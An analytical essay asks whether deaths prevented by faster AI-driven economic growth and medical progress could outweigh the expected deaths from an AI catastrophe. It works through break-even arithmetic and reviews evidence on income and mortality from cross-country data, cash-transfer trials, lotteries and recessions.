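# Could lives saved by AI-driven growth outweigh the risk of an AI catastrophe?

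## The argument and the numbers it has to beat

Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring large economic gains, but it may also bring an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss. People who fear such a catastrophe often want governments to slow AI down, and some want a global ban on the most advanced systems. Other writers reply that holding back growth also causes deaths, because poor people tend to die younger than rich people. They argue that a technology that speeds up growth worldwide might save more people than it puts at risk.

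Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Advanced AI will make the economy grow faster.
2. Economic growth lowers death rates.
3. Delaying AI therefore leaves people to die who would otherwise have lived longer.
4. The people whom faster AI saves outnumber the expected deaths from an AI catastrophe.

If all of this is true, faster development is the safer course. An event's expected deaths are the number of people it would kill multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people means 100 expected deaths.

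The comparison of lives saved with expected deaths depends on the alternative to building advanced AI now. If the alternative is never building it, the whole probability of catastrophe counts. If the alternative is building it ten years from now, only the part of that probability that the delay would remove counts. A delay that doesn't lower the probability would at most postpone a catastrophe.

### Who makes the argument

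*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Matthew Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating software engineering, so he has a commercial stake in the matter. He defends accelerating AI because it would benefit the billions of people alive today, chiefly through faster medical progress and greater prosperity. He writes that a decade's delay would mean the deaths of "nearly a billion people" whom AI-enabled medicine might have saved. He would accept one year of delay to cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, and would refuse ten years of delay to cut it by one point. But he thinks that the probability is already very low and that delay would barely change it, because technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through use.

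Barnett is responding to the paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that delay means an enormous loss but concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. Bostrom argued that a future spread across the universe could hold so many people that even a tiny change in the chance of reaching it outweighs any gain from arriving early. Barnett replies that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build their own civilization, so the loss to weigh is the eight billion people now alive. He adds that nobody can forecast effects over billions of years. The arithmetic below also counts only people alive today. Readers who give weight to future generations too will usually want a higher bar for accepting the risk.

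The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an earlier and much more forceful version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that an AI could have prevented, had it existed, a form of murder. He did not estimate the number of lives or weigh them against the probability of a catastrophe. The manifesto matters mainly as history, because it made the harm from delay central to a public dispute.

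The journalist Kelsey Piper agreed with Barnett that delaying AI would lead to more deaths. In *The costs of caution*, Piper (2023) pointed out that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. Her own grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought hastening AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She nevertheless favoured slowing down, because she judged the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe too high. She and Barnett disagree about the size of that risk and how delay would affect it.

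In a related argument, the economist James Broughel counts the deaths that regulation causes by making people poorer. Pethokoukis, in *AI acceleration*, discusses another related claim, that faster progress makes catastrophe itself less likely.

### Richer people and better medicine

These writers often conflate two ways AI could lengthen lives. Through the wealth channel, death rates fall because people and governments have more income to spend on food, housing, care and safety, as when a family becomes able to afford clean water and a clinic. Through the medical channel, death rates fall because AI speeds up the discovery of treatments, whatever happens to incomes. Even a millionaire benefits from this channel if their cancer becomes curable.

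Read literally, the numbered argument above is about the wealth channel, but most of its advocates rely on the medical channel when they count lives. Andreessen praises growth in general, but when he says that slower AI will kill people, his examples are new cures, pandemics, car crashes and friendly fire in war. (The last two fit neither channel neatly, though preventing them also depends more on a new device than on a higher income.) Piper mentions cheaper food and shelter, but most of her case is the prospect of hundreds of millions of AI researchers working on disease. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) likens building AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and it relies on medicine that halts ageing. Broughel's work on regulation relies most clearly on the wealth channel.

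Barnett combines both. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that the small size of the world economy holds medicine back. Nobody could have mass-produced MRI scanners in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because the scanners need liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computing, which other industries had yet to develop. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it stayed largely a laboratory curiosity until wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible in the 1940s. On this view, AI will extend lives mostly by building the industries that future treatments depend on.

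This is still the medical channel. Growth supplies the industrial base, but people live longer because a treatment exists, not because they have more to spend. Today's correlation between income and death rates therefore cannot settle whether Barnett and colleagues are right. The penicillin case also allows a narrower reading than theirs, that directed investment in one kind of manufacturing was enough, without the world economy first growing many times larger.

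Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's essay, objected that drug development is slow for reasons other than a lack of ideas. The GLP-1 drugs took about half a century to develop, and approval alone takes years. He estimated that if sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030, its drugs would start to matter in the early 2040s. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up specialised biological tools, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, while slowing the general-purpose language models that cause most of the worry. If he is right, caution would delay medical progress much less than supposed. Barnett answered that general-purpose agents will do far more for health than AlphaFold, and that their usefulness is what makes them risky. If so, a society cannot have the medical benefits first and the danger later.

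### Hazards, prices and discounts

The mortality hazard is the chance that a living person dies in a given year. If it stayed constant at *m*, remaining life expectancy would be 1/*m* years, so a hazard of 1% a year would give an average of 100 more years. Bostrom uses this formula to estimate how long people would live if medicine ended ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and someone who kept that hazard for life could expect to live roughly 1,400 years.

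The actual risk of death rises steeply with age, and the formula is badly wrong when applied to today's overall death rate. According to INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from the French demographic institute, 7.7 of every 1,000 people die in 2026. The formula would turn that into a life expectancy of 130 years, but the actual figure is 73.8. The death rate is low because the world has so many young people. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) warns about this effect. The regional figures also show it, with 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people in Europe and 7.5 in Africa, although Europeans live about 15 years longer.

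Economists compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US policymakers use a figure of about that size. The economist Charles Jones applies the VSL to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. This is something of a stretch, because the VSL comes from choices about very small risks to individuals, and nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid a 1% chance that everyone dies at once.

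Money also matters less to people who already have a lot of it. An extra $1,000 makes far more difference to someone who lives on $1,000 a year than to someone who lives on $100,000. Extra years of life keep their value much better, which is why, as Bostrom notes, societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer. So each further round of growth benefits people who are already comfortable less, but they would still lose a great deal if a catastrophe killed them.

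Discounting reduces the weight of benefits that arrive later. At 3% a year, a benefit 24 years away counts for about half as much as the same benefit today, and one a century away counts for about a twentieth. This greatly reduces the value of centuries of added life but barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon. Discounting therefore favours waiting when the only gain is longer life.

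### The break-even point

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million for 2025 in their updated figures, so the estimate is sound. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, about as many as the world has from all causes in 16 months.

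Doing the same calculation in years of life requires an estimate of how long people now alive have left. Bostrom takes a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 years, subtracts a median age of a little over 30, and rounds to 40. This is probably low, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood. A 1% chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of 0.4 years, or about five months. Only survivors can benefit, so to break even at a catastrophe probability of *p*, each must gain 40*p*/(1 − *p*) years. Dividing by 1 − *p* makes little difference at 1% but doubles the required gain at 50%.

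| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Time for as many people to die at today's rate | Added life needed per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 83 million | 16 months | 0.4 years |
| 10% | 830 million | 13 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 67 years | 40 years |

A gain of 0.4 years is modest, given that life expectancy in Northern America is almost 16 years longer than in Africa. But the gain has to be an average over everyone alive, including the old and the rich, and it has to come from AI, beyond the progress that would have happened anyway.

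If AI ended all death on arrival, each year of delay would lead to 62 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's population, and would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability by ten points, which is about 13 times better than breaking even. He would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, which is more than seven times worse. Few people who count only present lives would disagree with either judgment. The dispute is over the wide range of trade-offs between them. Barnett's figure of "nearly a billion" deaths from a ten-year delay is also high, since about 620 million people die in a decade at today's rate. Annual deaths are rising as the world's population ages, so a larger figure could be right for a delay some decades from now, but only if AI would have prevented practically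 all of those deaths.

### Counting deaths or counting years

A post on the forum LessWrong from autumn 2025 shows how much the answer depends on the unit used. In *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for "effective accelerationist"), the author considers whether to support a ten-year pause. The author assumed 60 million deaths a year and 40 years until AI matches people at most tasks, and guessed that a pause would halve the probability of doom from 10% to 5%. Without the pause, 2.4 billion people would die while waiting, and the risk of catastrophe would add 800 million expected deaths. With the pause, the figures are 3 billion and 400 million. The pause would therefore lead to 200 million more expected deaths overall, and the author weakly opposed it.

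As one reply observed, the margin is thin, at about 6% of the total. It also depends on AI abolishing death immediately unless it kills everyone. If AI arrived without a pause and only halved the death rate, nearly 300 million people would still die in the following ten years, and the comparison would favor the pause.

Another reader found a deeper fault in the aim of minimising deaths. By that measure, it makes no difference whether everyone dies today or in a hundred years, and if the population is growing, today is better because fewer people would die. The author accepted this conclusion, though most people would not. A second commenter proposed the obvious fix of counting years of healthy life instead.

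The correction changes the balance because growth can only postpone deaths. Most of the people whose deaths it postpones are likely to be old, and that share is likely to grow. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above, compared with 17% in 1995. Extinction would also kill every child and young adult, who would lose far more years of life than the old.

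Suppose, for illustration, that extra growth cuts the world's deaths by a tenth and that each postponed death gives someone ten more years of life. Growth would then prevent 6.2 million deaths a year, which would offset the expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction in a little over 13 years. If we count years of life instead, growth would add 62 million a year against an expected loss of 3.3 billion, and offsetting that loss would take more than half a century. This takes four times as long because the average person alive has four times as many years to lose as growth gives each person whose death it postpones.

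The gap closes under the strongest form of the medical channel. If AI could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, an 85-year-old who died during a delay would lose centuries of life, as would a child killed in a catastrophe, so counting deaths would work well enough. But death counts overstate the case for the more modest claim that AI will make people richer.

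## Income and death rates compared across countries and over time

The claim that AI will save lives by making people richer starts from comparisons between countries. On a graph of life expectancy against income per head, countries fall along a curve that rises steeply at low incomes and is nearly flat at high ones. Economists call it the Preston curve, after the demographer Samuel Preston, who first drew it in 1975.

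In *Wealthier is Healthier*, Pritchett and Summers (1996) sorted countries into four groups by their 1990 income per person, adjusted for differences in local prices. The poorest group averaged $660 and a life expectancy of 50 years, the second $1,727 and 61 years, the third $3,795 and 69 years, and the richest $11,422 and 76 years. Between the two poorest groups, about $1,100 of extra income went with 11 more years of life, while between the two richest, about $7,600 went with only seven.

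Life expectancy at a given level of income has also risen over time. In 1960 the second-poorest group of countries had an average income of $1,069 and a life expectancy of 43. The poorest group in 1990 had a much lower income, but its life expectancy was seven years higher. China in 2000 was about as rich as the United States had been in the 1880s, but its life expectancy of about 72 matched that of the United States in 1970 (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006, *The Determinants of Mortality*).

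If life expectancy depended only on income, countries would move along a fixed curve relating the two as they grew richer. Preston estimated how much longer people would have lived if each country had moved along the old curve to its new income, and attributed the rest of the gain to an upward shift in the curve. In 1975, he estimated that rising income alone explained only about 15% of the increase in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, leaving about 85% for the shift. Income records from the 1930s are poor, so the split is rough. But as Cutler and colleagues note, no country in 1930 had an income high enough to predict the life expectancy that many countries had reached by 1960.

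Preston's later work gave income a larger role. In 1980 he attributed about half of the gain in life expectancy in developing countries other than China to income, literacy and food supply combined. *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022) re-estimates the curve over 150 years and confirms its upward shift. It also shows that life expectancy kept rising between 1920 and 1970, even though average incomes stagnated or fell in many countries from 1914 to 1950.

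Movement along the curve corresponds fairly well to the wealth channel. Shifts in the curve correspond less closely to the medical channel, because they reflect anything that lengthens life at a given income, such as schooling or boiling milk, as well as new drugs. Some of these improvements also required money, since a vaccine does little for a country that can't pay anyone to administer it.

### Does growth itself save lives?

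The Preston curve can't show whether higher income causes longer life. Healthy people can work and earn more, so part of the correlation may come from health raising income (reverse causation). A third factor may also raise both (confounding). For instance, a competent government might attract investment and run good clinics. Either problem would make income's effect on lifespan look larger than it is.

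Pritchett and Summers made the best-known attempt to get around both problems. They studied 58 developing countries between 1960 and 1985 and estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in infant mortality for each 1% rise in income. When they compared income and mortality levels, the elasticity was −0.71. When they compared changes within each country over five-year periods, which removes the effect of anything fixed, such as climate, it shrank to −0.24. It fell to −0.19 when they also allowed for schooling. Most of the apparent effect in the comparison of levels therefore came from other differences between countries.

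Changes within a country can mislead too, since a new government might improve both the economy and the hospitals. Pritchett and Summers therefore used instruments, which are factors that change income but can affect health only through income. Of their four instruments, the one that best fits this definition was a change in the terms of trade, the prices of a country's exports relative to those of its imports. A country that exports copper grows richer when the world price of copper rises, and that price doesn't depend on the health of the country's infants. The other three were the share of investment in the economy, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and the distortion of the exchange rate.

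Every instrument gave a larger effect than −0.19. The four were almost unrelated to one another, so a single hidden factor is unlikely to have produced all the results. Pritchett and Summers's tests cast doubt on the black-market premium, probably because it rises sharply during civil unrest, which harms infants directly. The other three instruments together gave −0.29.

This is evidence of causation, but weaker than the agreement between the instruments suggests. The terms of trade, which the two economists trusted most, gave an elasticity of −0.98 with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. Only the investment share gave a precise estimate by itself (−0.35), and they conceded that it was more open to confounding. For example, a government that attracts investment may well also build sewers, which reduce deaths whether or not incomes rise.

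The estimates grew in magnitude over longer periods, from −0.15 across five years to −0.43 across three decades, and Pritchett and Summers settled on a long-run range of −0.2 to −0.4. At −0.4, 1% more income throughout the developing world would have prevented about 53,000 deaths of children under five each year.

The effect on life expectancy was much smaller, with an elasticity of 0.015. A 10% rise in income added about a month, and the estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bad data may explain some of this, because statisticians calculated life expectancy in many poor countries from infant mortality and a standard formula, without observing adult deaths. But income should also affect adults less, because better food and sanitation prevent infections, which caused 71% of deaths among children under five in developing countries and 31% of deaths among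 everyone older. Road deaths and heart disease can increase as people grow richer.

### Knowledge, public health and growth

Cutler and colleagues doubt that economic growth contributed so much to longer lives. They report that between 1960 and 2000, life expectancy rose hardly any more in countries that grew faster, whether measured over 10, 20 or 40 years. Nearly all of China's post-war fall in infant mortality came before its growth accelerated in 1980. India's infant mortality fell more slowly after the reforms of the early 1990s sped up its growth.

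This seems to contradict Pritchett and Summers, who found that income growth explained about 40% of the differences between countries in how much infant mortality fell. Some of the disagreement arises because they measured percentage falls. *Global Patterns of Income and Health* finds that growth is correlated with larger percentage falls in child mortality but not with larger absolute falls. Suppose one country cuts infant deaths from 20 to 10 per 1,000 births and another cuts them from 150 to 120. The first country has the larger percentage fall, 50% compared with 20%, but the second saves three times as many infants per 1,000 births. Comparing lives saved with expected deaths from a catastrophe requires the absolute number.

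The longer historical record also suggests that knowledge matters more than income in reducing death rates. In England, life expectancy stayed at about 41 from 1820 to 1870, the years of greatest industrialisation, probably because disease spread easily in the crowded new cities. Its lasting rise began only after 1870, and germ theory soon gave governments a reason to clean up water and waste. By one estimate that Cutler and colleagues cite, clean water explains half of the fall in US mortality in the first third of the 20th century. US life expectancy rose by another seven years between 1960 and 2000. Lower mortality from heart disease and strokes accounts for 70% of that gain, and medical advances may explain as much as two-thirds of the improvement in those diseases. At that upper estimate, medical advances against these diseases added a little over three years to life expectancy.

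Cutler and colleagues' best guess is that knowledge, science and technology drove the decline in mortality, and that poor countries need capable institutions to put known treatments to use. They admit that the evidence for many of the links is weak or missing. New ideas also improved health by raising productivity, which paid for food and housing.

Their argument also poses a problem for the claim that AI would save lives through better medicine. In 2002 diarrhoeal diseases killed 1.8 million people, although a cheap mixture of salts and sugar treats them. More than a million people died of diseases such as measles and whooping cough, for which vaccines had existed for decades. An AI that discovered better treatments would not by itself get them to patients.

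Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, studied the reverse effect, of health on income. From the 1940s, penicillin, DDT and other innovations spread across the world within a few years. Countries with a lot of malaria or tuberculosis stood to gain most, for reasons that had little to do with their own economic growth. Acemoglu and Johnson combined each country's disease pattern around 1940 with the dates of the new interventions to predict how far its mortality would fall. Life expectancy in their main sample of 47 countries rose by 17 years by 1980, and the prediction accounted for about 10 of those years. It did not explain changes before 1940, as expected if the innovations were responsible.

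By 1980, each 1% increase in life expectancy had raised population by about 1.7% and reduced income per head by about 1.3% (standard error 0.56 points), probably because more people had to share the same land and machinery.

This was the medical channel working on a huge scale without faster growth in the countries that benefited. If longer lives temporarily lowered income per head, they could also have hidden a real benefit of income to health. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge this possibility, as do Cutler and colleagues. The finding of almost no correlation between growth and health after 1960 is therefore weaker evidence against the wealth channel than it first appears.

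*Disease and Development Revisited* (2013) argues that Acemoglu and Johnson's result depends on assuming that a country's initial health had no effect on its later growth, although healthier children tend to become more productive adults. The dispute is hard to settle with these data because the method compares countries that started out healthy with countries that started out sick. Controlling for initial health therefore removes much of the variation the method relies on. In any case, Acemoglu and Johnson did not estimate how much a country's death rate falls as it gets richer, and their result comes from a period when many of the countries depended heavily on farmland.

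### Rich and poor within one country

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these difficulties, because they share a government and, in principle, have access to the same medical knowledge. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014* (Chetty, Stepner and colleagues, 2016) matched US tax records to death records for people aged 40 to 76. Men in the richest 1% at age 40 could expect to live 14.6 years longer than men in the poorest 1%. For women the gap was 10.1 years.

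Life expectancy rose with income across the whole range, but at higher incomes each extra year of life corresponded to a much larger increase in income. An increase from $14,000 to $20,000 a year corresponded to about 0.8 more years of life, as did an increase from $224,000 to $1.95 million.

These figures don't measure how many years of life extra income adds, because people who fall ill often stop working. To address this, Chetty and colleagues used each person's income from two years earlier, or from age 61 for those who were older. This accounts for someone who loses a job shortly before dying of cancer, but not for someone whose childhood illness kept them out of college. Cutler and colleagues think the low earnings of sick people explain much of the correlation between income and health within countries.

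Habits and location also affect how long people live. Among the poorest quarter of Americans, life expectancy differed by about 4.5 years between the best and worst areas. Poor people lived shorter lives in areas where they smoked more, but measures of access to medical care had no significant correlation with their longevity. Some researchers also blame the stress of low status for poor people's shorter lives. To the extent that they are right, growth that raised every income equally would do little to help, because everyone's rank would stay the same.

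The newest evidence is *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* (Hagen, Laun and colleagues, 2025), which covers almost 9.4 million people aged 40 or older and nearly 3.9 million deaths up to 2021. The gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest men grew from 3.5 years in the 1960s to 10.9 years in the 2010s. Among women, it grew from 3.8 years in the 1970s to 8.6 years in the 2010s.

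Income inequality in Sweden fell until about 1990, and the welfare state expanded. If extra money by itself kept people alive, the gap in death rates between rich and poor should have narrowed over those decades. Hagen and colleagues suspect a third factor, such as how quickly people adopt healthier habits. In 1968, Swedes with low incomes were less likely to smoke than those with high incomes. By 2017, the odds of smoking were more than four times as high for low-income men as for high-income men, and nearly three times as high for low-income women as for high-income women.

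The Swedish figures make it hard to treat the 14.6-year gap in the United States as a forecast of how much longer poor people would live if their incomes rose. They don't rule out an effect of income, because money might have become more useful for health as medicine and health advice improved, though Sweden's tax-funded health care makes that less likely. They are also weak evidence about countries where people still lack food and clean water. Trials that give people cash and studies of recessions test the effect of income more directly.

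### What a doubling of income would do

Suppose income per head doubles in two countries, one matching the 1990 averages for Pritchett and Summers's poorest group and the other matching those for their richest. With an elasticity of −0.4, infant mortality falls by about 24% in each country (2^−0.4 ≈ 0.76).

In the poor country, infant deaths fall from 114 to 86 per 1,000 births, so about 28 more babies in every 1,000 survive. Life expectancy at birth is 50, but that average includes the infants who die, so those who survive live about 56 years (50 ÷ 0.886). The doubling therefore adds 0.0276 × 56, or about 1.6 years, to life expectancy at birth. In the rich country, infant deaths fall from 9 to 6.8 per 1,000, and the same calculation gives 0.17 years, or two months.

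Other ways of using the same data give very different answers:

| Basis for the estimate | Gain in the poor country | Gain in the rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths only, elasticity −0.2 | 0.8 years | 0.1 years |
| Infant deaths only, elasticity −0.4 | 1.6 years | 0.2 years |
| Life expectancy, elasticity 0.015 | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| Slope of the 1990 Preston curve | 7.9 years | 4.4 years |

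The last row is the difference in life expectancy between neighbouring income groups, divided by the number of income doublings between them. It is several times higher than the other rows because it assumes that income causes the whole difference between rich and poor countries. In the third row, the gain is larger for the rich country than for the poor one only because the formula adds the same percentage to a longer life. Pritchett and Summers excluded countries with incomes above $6,000 from their estimates, so all the elasticity figures for the rich country are extrapolations.

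The extrapolation hardly matters for infants, because life expectancy would rise by only 0.7 years even if the rich country prevented every infant death. Rich countries could gain much more from fewer deaths in old age, but these studies provide the least evidence on how income affects those deaths. In high-income countries in 2002, children under five accounted for less than 1% of deaths and the elderly for about three-quarters.

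Using these gains in the break-even calculation has another problem, because that calculation is about how much extra life each person alive today would need. Lower infant mortality mainly helps babies born after incomes rise and adds almost nothing to the remaining life of a 30-year-old, though it may be an excellent reason to want growth in poor countries.

### When growth is much faster

These estimates come from economies growing at ordinary rates. Even in South Korea, one of the great successes of the period, income per head quintupled between 1960 and 1990 by growing about 5.5% a year. Some forecasts for AI involve growth of 30% a year. At that rate, income would double in less than three years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

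Health may lag behind rapid income growth. In Pritchett and Summers's data, doubling income would cut infant mortality by about 10% using the elasticity estimated over five years, and by about 21% using the one estimated over two decades. They suggest that some benefits, such as those of better sanitation, take a long time to appear, though measurement error may also have made the short-run effect look too small. A country whose income rises quickly can still need years to lay pipes and train nurses. People who are already old may not live to see benefits that take 20 years to arrive.

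The historical record can also overstate the effect of growth by including improvements that would have happened without it. Pritchett and Summers found that infant mortality fell by about 5% every five years regardless of income. Over the 23 years that an economy needs to double at 3% growth, this trend alone would cut infant deaths by about a fifth. Over a doubling that took less than three years, it would cut them by less than 3%. Expecting a sudden doubling to bring the same improvement as past ones would therefore credit growth with two decades of other progress.

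Very fast growth could be disruptive, as it was in England's industrial cities. Its effect on health would also depend on who received the money. Pritchett and Summers accept that income could rise without improving health if the gains went entirely to the richest 1%.

However, their method could miss an important benefit of growth, because it compares countries with one another and treats anything that improves health everywhere at once as part of the common trend. If Barnett and his co-authors are right that medicine depends on the wider economy, the benefit would appear as an upward shift of the Preston curve rather than as an effect of any one country's income, so a small elasticity doesn't refute them. The shift isn't proof that they are right, though, because life expectancy rose during decades when world incomes barely grew.

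## Experiments and economic shocks that change people's income

Researchers can largely avoid reverse causation and confounding by studying income changes whose causes had nothing to do with health. For example, a charity might give money to randomly chosen villages, someone might win a lottery, or a legislature might cut the pensions of everyone born after a certain date. If people who received more money then die at a different rate from similar people who didn't, the money is the likely cause.

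### Cash grants in poor countries

The strongest evidence that money can save lives comes from western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households, mostly in 2015 and 2016, with no conditions on how they used it. This was about 75% of what such a household spent in a year, and it arrived in three payments over eight months. A random draw decided which of 653 villages took part, and families there qualified if they lived under a thatched roof, a sign of poverty.

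Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, surveyed the villages again in 2023 and recorded more than 100,000 births, including 6,347 in eligible households during the period of the grants. In comparison villages, about 40 of every 1,000 babies born to eligible households died before their first birthday. The grants lowered that number by 19.5, or 48%. This estimate includes the benefit of local spending by recipients in nearby villages. A simpler comparison gives a fall of 17.9 (44%). Deaths before the age of five fell by 45%, mostly because more babies survived their first year.

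When the payments overlapped with the month of birth, there were about 40 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births. Cash that came before the pregnancy made almost no difference. After the programme ended, infant mortality in the grant villages soon returned to the level in the other villages.

The money seems to have reduced infant deaths mainly through its effects on mothers. In late pregnancy and the first three months after birth, they worked 24 fewer hours a week, a cut of 53%. The share of births in hospitals rose from 44% to about 64%. But infant deaths fell by about 20 per 1,000 even in areas far from a hospital, where mothers did not use hospitals significantly more, so hospital care can't be the whole explanation. Interviews with relatives about how each child had died suggested that deaths from causes such as premature birth and birth complications fell the most, by 75%.

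Births rose temporarily by about 10%, but a change in who had children is unlikely to explain the fall in infant deaths. Deaths fell most among babies born in the first nine months after payments began, whose mothers were already pregnant when they learned of the grant. Walker and colleagues also relied on families to remember and report deaths. If recipients generally under-reported them, families in the grant villages should also have reported fewer deaths from before the programme, and they did not.

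The effect is larger than comparisons between countries would predict. The strongest long-run elasticity that Pritchett and Summers accepted was −0.4, which implies that a 75% rise in income would cut infant mortality by about 20% (1.75^−0.4 ≈ 0.80). Walker and colleagues report that the simple correlation between countries' incomes and infant mortality in 2014 predicts a fall of 36%. One likely reason the effect was larger is that families spent much of the grant within a few months, so their spending around the time of a birth may have risen by far more than 75%. The trial is therefore good evidence that extreme poverty kills infants, but it doesn't show how many infants would survive if incomes grew steadily by the same amount.

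The quick return to the old death rate is limited evidence against the case for growth. Recipients were still consuming 10–13% more three to seven years later, but this was only about a fifth of the increase in the first months. Walker and colleagues point out that their data could not have detected the small fall in mortality that such a gain would imply. Unlike a grant that a family spends once, lasting growth would still provide extra income when the next child was born.

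A more serious limit is that nearly all of the fall in infant deaths occurred in the poorer half of the eligible households. Their better-off neighbours, who owned roughly twice as much, also earned more because recipients spent money locally, but their infant mortality did not clearly change. The neighbours gained less money, so the trial might have missed a small effect. Even so, the pattern matches the flattening of the Preston curve, and it appeared among people whom almost anyone in a rich country would consider poor.

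Evidence from other programmes is weaker. In a trial in Rwanda that Walker and colleagues cite, two children died in the group that received cash and 13 in the comparison group. This fall of about 70% was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. A 2023 paper by Aaron Richterman (*A conversation with Aaron Richterman*, 2025) and his co-authors linked government cash transfers to lower mortality from all causes across low- and middle-income countries. The transfers were not randomly assigned, so better clinics in the same years could explain some of the fall in deaths.

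Many programmes also attach conditions to the money, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the money itself. *Evaluation and Forecasting Analysis of the Association of Conditional Cash Transfer* estimates that programmes in Brazil, Ecuador and Mexico may have prevented 738,919 child deaths between 2000 and 2019, but some of that benefit could come from the conditions. A Nigerian programme in the review *Cash transfer, maternal and child health outcomes* paid pregnant women $14 if they attended check-ups before and after the birth and gave birth in a health facility. Child survival rose by six percentage points, mainly because fewer fetuses died. A payment of $14 is too small to relieve much poverty, so the medical care probably caused most of the improvement.

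### Lotteries and pensions in rich countries

The best test of whether extra wealth keeps people in rich countries alive comes from Swedish lotteries. For *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (2016), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues matched lottery players to national health and death records. Their sample contained 439,234 observations, most of which were small prizes from bank accounts that entered savers in a draw instead of paying interest. The rest came from a monthly subscription lottery and a scratch-card game. The prizes were worth almost $1 billion in total, about a hundred times as much as in any earlier study of lottery players' health. Three-quarters of that money was in prizes of roughly $20,000 to $800,000, or 1 to 40 years of a typical Swede's disposable income.

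People who buy more tickets win more often, and they may differ from other people in their health. Cesarini and colleagues therefore compared only players whose prizes differed in size by chance, such as savers who had won the same number of prizes in the same draw. Large prizes had no detectable effect on mortality. The results ruled out an effect on deaths over ten years even one-sixth as large as the usual difference in death rates between richer and poorer Swedes. For example, if a certain gap in wealth went with 12% fewer deaths, giving people that much money would prevent less than 2% of deaths.

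The estimated effects were also well below the ordinary difference between richer and poorer Swedes when Cesarini and colleagues looked separately at groups defined by age, income, sex, health and education. They did find hints that winners took slightly fewer drugs for anxiety and sleeplessness. The widening gap in Swedish life expectancy had already raised the suspicion that something other than money makes richer Swedes live longer, and the results overall support it.

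This result may not apply to other people. The players were about ten years older on average than a randomly chosen Swedish adult, and a prize at 55 can't undo the effects of a deprived childhood. Cesarini and colleagues also limit their conclusion to affluent countries with extensive safety nets. A poor American who can't afford a doctor might gain much more.

Lottery studies also miss the part of wealth's effect on survival that comes through public spending. Winners can spend more on food and housing, but their local hospital's budget stays the same. National growth would also raise tax revenue, which the government could use to hire more nurses or buy more expensive drugs. The Swedish study is therefore strong evidence that private wealth does little for survival in a country like Sweden, but almost no evidence about the value of public spending.

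In the United States, legislation in the 1970s gave people born after 1 January 1917 sharply lower Social Security pensions than people born just before. In *The Impact of Income on Mortality*, Snyder and Evans (2006) used death records and census data to compare the two groups, and found that the group with higher pensions had a significantly higher death rate. By contrast, witnesses at a congressional hearing suggested that the lower pensions would cause more deaths among the elderly, as NBER's *Lower Social Security Benefits Reduced Mortality* recounts.

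The group with lower pensions responded by doing more paid work after retirement, and Snyder and Evans suggest that moderate work benefits older people's health. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of less money and more work, and does not show that pension money itself raises mortality. If work protects health, less money could still be harmful by itself. The study does show that extra income can change how people live, and that the change can cancel any benefit the money brings.

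Receiving money can also cause harm in the short term. Evans and Moore found in *The Short-Term Mortality Consequences of Income Receipt* that deaths increased just after people received monthly Social Security payments, military wages, the 2001 US tax rebates and Alaska's annual dividend to residents. People spend more when the money comes in, and the extra activity can lead to traffic accidents, heart attacks and strokes. The increase was large, but it is weak evidence of how a permanently higher income affects lifespan.

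### Why fewer people die in recessions

Death rates in the United States have often fallen when the economy shrank, the opposite of what we would expect if higher incomes keep people alive. *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (Ruhm, 2000) found that total deaths rose in good times and fell in bad times, as did deaths from eight of the ten causes it examined. Suicide was an important exception. Smoking and obesity also increased as the economy strengthened.

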